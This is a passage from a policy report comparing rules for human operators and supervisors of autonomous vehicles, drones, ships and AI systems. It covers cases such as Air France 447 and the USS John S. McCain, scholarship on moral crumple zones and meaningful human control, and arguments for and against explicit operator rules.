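|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | DMV rules in force; SB 1246 adopted, operative July 2028 | Adopted, applies from 20 January 2027 | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 | Adopted, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
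| Operator | Remote driver or remote assistant | Supervisor | Master, supported by a remote operations centre | People assigned by the company using the system |
| Qualifications | Driver: permit, driving record and training. Assistant: licence and training | No specific qualification for the supervisor | Suited to the role, under flag-state control | Necessary competence, training and authority |
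| Machines per person | No fixed limit; company explains its staffing method | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Information and link | Continuous monitoring over a redundant network | Complete and accurate view of the machine | Goals for connectivity and remote operation | Output the person can interpret |
| Power to intervene | Stop or immobilise the vehicle | Stop, start or move to a safe position | Master keeps overall responsibility | Ignore, reverse or stop |
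| Response time | 30 seconds for emergency officials; no limit for cars' requests | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Security | Cybersecurity is part of the safety case | Controls withstand foreseeable malicious attempts | Ship and port security code covers the centre | System resists attempts to alter its behaviour |
| Liability and penalties | Permit restrictions; penalties up to $10,000 per vehicle from July 2028 | Mainly under product liability and national law | Code does not decide liability | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; compensation under other laws |

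The EU has also updated its defective products law, and member states had to implement the changes by 9 December 2026. The law treats software as a product, so an injured person may be able to claim against the company that supplied a faulty AI system. This helps after an accident but does not specify when the operator should intervene.

### How other rules fill some of the gaps

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 is clearer about who is responsible. A person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car becomes a "user-in-charge" and is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The company behind the technology is responsible for that instead. For cars without a user-in-charge, a licensed company takes on the operator's duties. The Act is law, but the government planned to bring the full system into use only in the second half of 2027.

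The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and the allotted time runs out. The Act requires that time to be long enough for the user to prepare, and the car must cope safely if nobody responds, but the Act doesn't set a number of seconds. A short period would favour the company over the user, so regulators will need to consider slow drivers as well as average ones.

Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since 2021, requires "technical supervision" of driverless vehicles. The supervisor can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but need not watch it constantly. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification, as well as a driving licence and training. This is far stricter than California's requirements for an assistant.

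An engineer may better understand why a vehicle has failed, but an operator doesn't need an engineering degree to recognise a school bus, and none of the experiments on takeovers or wrong advice shows that a degree would help. A test of how well candidates answer real requests would be more relevant. Requiring a degree also makes it more expensive to add staff for busy hours, which could lengthen the queue of requests.

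UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. Under the regulation, the car normally waits at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it begins a manoeuvre to stop safely. A broader UN regulation, which also covers driverless vehicles, was due for a vote in June 2026 and was planned to take effect in early 2027.

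Unlike most of the numbers in these rules, the ten seconds can be compared with many experiments. It is comfortably longer than the average first reaction in simulators, but shorter than the slowest drivers took when there was no urgency, and much shorter than drivers in the motorway study needed to steer steadily. Under the regulation, the car stops if nobody takes over, which protects against slow reactions. It offers less protection when a driver takes the wheel after three seconds and then steers badly.

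US drone rules are the only ones here with a simple limit on machines per person. Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations, in force since 2016, allows a pilot to fly one small drone at a time, within sight. The agency can waive both restrictions. The limit is easy to understand and enforce, but it would make large delivery fleets very expensive. A drone that can avoid obstacles and land by itself also may not need a full-time pilot.

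In August 2025 the agency proposed Part 108 for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Responsibility would move from individual pilots to companies, with an operations supervisor in charge and flight coordinators overseeing the drones. Under the simpler of two types of approval, a package delivery company could have up to 100 active drones. This would limit the harm one company could cause, but a fleet cap doesn't determine each coordinator's workload. Ten coordinators with ten drones each have a very different job from one coordinator with a hundred, especially when a thunderstorm forces every drone to land.

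## Arguments for and against explicit rules on the operator's role

A cap on drones per pilot, a required engineering degree and a code that only sets goals reflect different views of how much a rule should say about the operator. People who want explicit rules can argue as follows:

1. Older rules presuppose a person who sees what is happening, decides what to do and acts.
2. Autonomous systems take over some of these functions.
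3. Nobody then assigns the person's remaining duties, or provides the time, information and staff to carry them out.
4. A rule should therefore name who holds those duties and under what conditions.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a rule would solve the problem better than guidance, lawsuits or better engineering. Critics who doubt this can accept the first three statements and still reject the fourth.

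### Do older rules presuppose a person?

Some older rules explicitly name who is responsible. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, notes that this wording has stayed the same for decades, while autopilots have taken over most of the flying. The rule doesn't address whether the pilot has enough time or information to exercise this responsibility. In nuclear regulation, the search for hidden assumptions found some requirements that implied manual action, but most didn't specify who acts. So the first statement is true of some rules but false of many others.

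Explicit rules for operators fit the way organisations check safety. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (2024), describe two separate checks in the UK's Royal Navy. Equipment authorities establish that a machine is safe to operate, and training authorities establish that people operate it safely. Britain checks road safety in the same way, with a test certificate for the car and a licence for the driver.

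When a machine uses a neural network to operate itself, the training authority has no means of examining the network's training data, and the equipment authority's usual software certification can't assess the network's decisions. Spayne and colleagues propose a third check, that the system is "safe to operate itself safely". They were still testing the idea in interviews when they published it. The check would mostly cover the machine, but they say anyone who might intervene in an emergency would still need training.

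Jones argued in *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015) that the law should treat people and machines as interdependent, because people remain involved in automated systems. Interviewees told Spayne and colleagues that some developers of autonomous ships and cars had learned this after assuming that nobody would ever need manual control. They often left out the controls and displays, then had to add them later or abandon the trials.

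### Responsibility without control

If nobody assigns a duty before an accident, people may assign it afterwards to whoever was nearest. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include Three Mile Island, the Uber crash in Tempe and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

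Ice crystals had blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without their usual stall protection. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Its angle to the oncoming air then became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning restarted. At one point two pilots were moving their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

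French investigators listed the crew's errors, the crew's training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Under the rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and no certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot. When that interaction fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that seems to have malfunctioned. Elish's account supports the third statement better than the headlines do, because it identifies something the regulator left out.

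She limits her argument to public blame rather than legal liability, and she doesn't claim that every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. For example, the manufacturer got the blame for the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. This was perhaps because investigators had months to study the software before the press reported the accidents.

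Operators can also face formal punishment. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let the crew transfer steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

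Unclear responsibility can also keep useful machines out of use. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, starts from the observation that commanders who remain responsible will avoid even advanced systems they don't trust. A rule that clarified who is responsible for what could therefore help developers too.

### What is the operator for?

Lawmakers who worry about an algorithm's mistakes often respond by requiring a person to be involved. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists, begun by Fitts, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Like designers who rely on those lists, the lawmakers overlook how the person and the machine work together.

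They recommend that lawmakers state what the person is there to do. They list nine possible purposes, including correcting errors, taking over in a breakdown, giving reasons to the people affected, slowing a process down and preserving jobs. Each purpose calls for different powers. An operator who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who only explains the machine's decisions must understand them but needs no power to change them, and one who is there to take the blame only has to be present.

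Companies may not describe these purposes honestly. A company that puts a person at the wheel of an automated truck to absorb liability is unlikely to admit it. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter scrutiny for companies that describe the role accurately, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for those that don't. But a regulator would still have to find out which descriptions are accurate, and couldn't do that from a written job description alone.

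Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, approach the question through moral responsibility. Their subject is mainly autonomous weapons, where critics fear that nobody could fairly answer for a wrongful killing. They set two conditions for meaningful control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
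- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) explains that tracking depends mostly on whether the machine's behaviour follows its controller's reasons, and less on a direct causal link such as a steering wheel. An automatic brake that stops for a pedestrian may therefore satisfy tracking better than a driver who is looking at a phone. This account gives some support to assigning responsibility explicitly, but the responsible person need not be the operator.

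*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) argues that requiring only an operator's presence is too loose, citing short decision times, incomplete information and automation bias.

Turning the idea into law has proved difficult. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) notes that the concept has remained relatively vague and contested among lawyers. In practice, people's reasons also conflict. A delivery company wants its robots to be both safe and fast, and the tracking condition doesn't specify how much delay the company should accept to avoid one collision, so an inspector would still need a threshold.

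### Requiring a human, defining the role and requiring proof

Much of the debate conflates three choices: whether a rule should require a human operator, define what the operator does, or require proof that the operator can do it.

Suppose a port uses driverless trucks, and the law requires a remote supervisor to stop any truck that is about to hit someone. A worker steps out 30 metres ahead of a truck moving at 5 metres per second, and the truck's sensors fail to detect him. The truck will reach him in six seconds, but the supervisor needs nine seconds on average to notice the danger, understand it and send a stop command.

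| What the rule requires | Effect on the design | After a collision |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor | The company adds a desk, a screen and a stop button | The company can show that it complied, while the supervisor failed in her duty |
| A supervisor with a defined role | The company gives her the information and powers for that role, or assigns collisions to the truck | It is clear who held the duty, though it may have been impossible |
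| Proof that she can perform the role | Timed trials fail, so the company has to change the trucks or her job | A company that ignored the trials has little defence |

A court might find the company negligent in any of these cases, depending on national law. But under the first rule, the injured worker's lawyer would have to prove that nobody could have stopped the truck in time, while under the third, the company's own trials would already show it. If the trials instead showed that a supervisor had plenty of time to stop the truck, and she ignored a clear alarm, it would be fairer to hold her responsible.

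The trials would also push the company towards a better design. If it slowed the trucks to 3 metres per second, a truck would cover 27 metres in the nine seconds, leaving 3 metres to stop. That would be just enough for an average supervisor, but a slower one would react too late. At 2 metres per second, a brisk walk, the supervisor would have about 14 seconds to react. The port might find that speed too slow to be worthwhile and fit an independent automatic brake instead. The supervisor could then deal with stranded trucks and call for help, tasks she has time for.

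*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the best-known objection to requiring human oversight without such proof. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require. Worse, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the person in charge. According to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he has since pointed out that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. The port supervisor faces similar time pressure.

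Fraud detection in Michigan shows both the value of human review and its limits. The state's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of the fully automated accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so review may not account for the whole difference. Even if it does, nearly half of the reviewed accusations were wrong, and these errors carried the authority of a human decision.

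Green objects to rules that simply require a human overseer, but he still wants some oversight. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm, with empirical evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and then get democratic approval before adopting it.

His evidence concerns government decisions about people, and it may not predict how well operators control machines. An operator usually sees soon that a robot has stopped, whereas an official may never learn that an accusation was false. But the false reassurance he describes also occurs with machines, as Boeing's hazard rating for the 737 MAX showed.

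Whether the law should require a human at all depends partly on the field. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compared US policy on defence and transport. In defence, people fear that humans will lose control over life-and-death decisions, while in transport many see removing the driver as the main benefit. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct from indirect human control and expect detailed rules to differ between fields. Presumably a stop button is direct control and a speed limit that engineers set in advance is indirect. Performance matters far more for the port trucks than for weapons, because good trial results won't persuade someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to decide to kill.

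A regulator can also require proof that a safeguard works without requiring that the safeguard be a human. If the port relies on its supervisor to prevent collisions, it has to show that she can, and if it relies on an automatic brake, it has to test the brake. Part 53 works roughly this way in its treatment of whether a plant's safety depends on human action.

### The case against detailed rules

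Detailed staffing rules can preserve jobs that no longer make anyone safer. Crootof and colleagues call these "warm body" roles, because the person only has to be there. Professionals have an interest in keeping their work and can easily present it as error correction. Protecting jobs is a legitimate political aim, but it may leave other people worse off, for example if automated trucks would have fewer accidents without a driver. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state this aim openly so that people can debate the tradeoff, and an explicit rule could help if it gave job protection as its reason.

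Some systems are safer if nobody intervenes, especially those that have to react within seconds. For this reason, designers of some aircraft prevent pilots from overriding certain protective commands. Elish agrees that automation has made flying much safer overall. A rule that let every operator override every function would have protected the Three Mile Island crew's ability to cut back the emergency cooling.

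An operator can also be right to break a rule. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a computer warning that the United States had launched missiles. He disregarded his orders because he judged it a false alarm, and he was right. The case is famous because he was right, so it is weak evidence of how often an officer in his position would be. It also concerned a decision to start a war, where a needless intervention by the machine would have been far worse than a truck stopping for no reason.

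Performance-based rules, like the goal-based code for ships, offer a way to avoid freezing a design. Crootof and colleagues compare three US regulators that already apply human factors engineering, with different amounts of detail:

| Regulator | Approach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Railroad Administration | Detailed binding rules | Displays use no more than seven colours |
| NRC | General rules with detailed guidance | 563 pages of guidelines on displays and controls |
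| Food and Drug Administration, for some medical devices | General rules with general guidance | Tests show that the intended users can use the device effectively |

An inspector can easily count colours, but a company with a better display in eight colours would break the rule. The medical device rule allows any number of colours if users succeed in tests, though someone has to judge whether those tests were realistic. This rule comes close to requiring proof, which suggests that supporters of performance-based rules and supporters of explicit operator rules could agree on more than they expect. Crootof and colleagues call all three regimes successful, but they compare how regulators write the rules and give no accident rates to show which works best.

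Another option is to let companies define the operator's job and make them pay for the harm. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article, proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to the people outside it who create AI products. It argues that current law, including contracts that limit liability, makes it harder for injured people to recover their losses. The change would stop the port from passing the cost of a bad design to its supervisor, and might persuade it to fit the brake if the expected claims cost more than the brake. But lawsuits usually begin after someone has been hurt, and a small company may not have the money to pay.

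One of the railway rules avoids several of these objections. It requires companies to document their assumptions about human performance in a form they can later compare with experience in service, but it doesn't dictate the number of staff or the design of the screen. Under a similar rule, the port would have had to write down its assumption that its supervisor could respond within six seconds, and a few weeks of logs might have shown that she needed longer.
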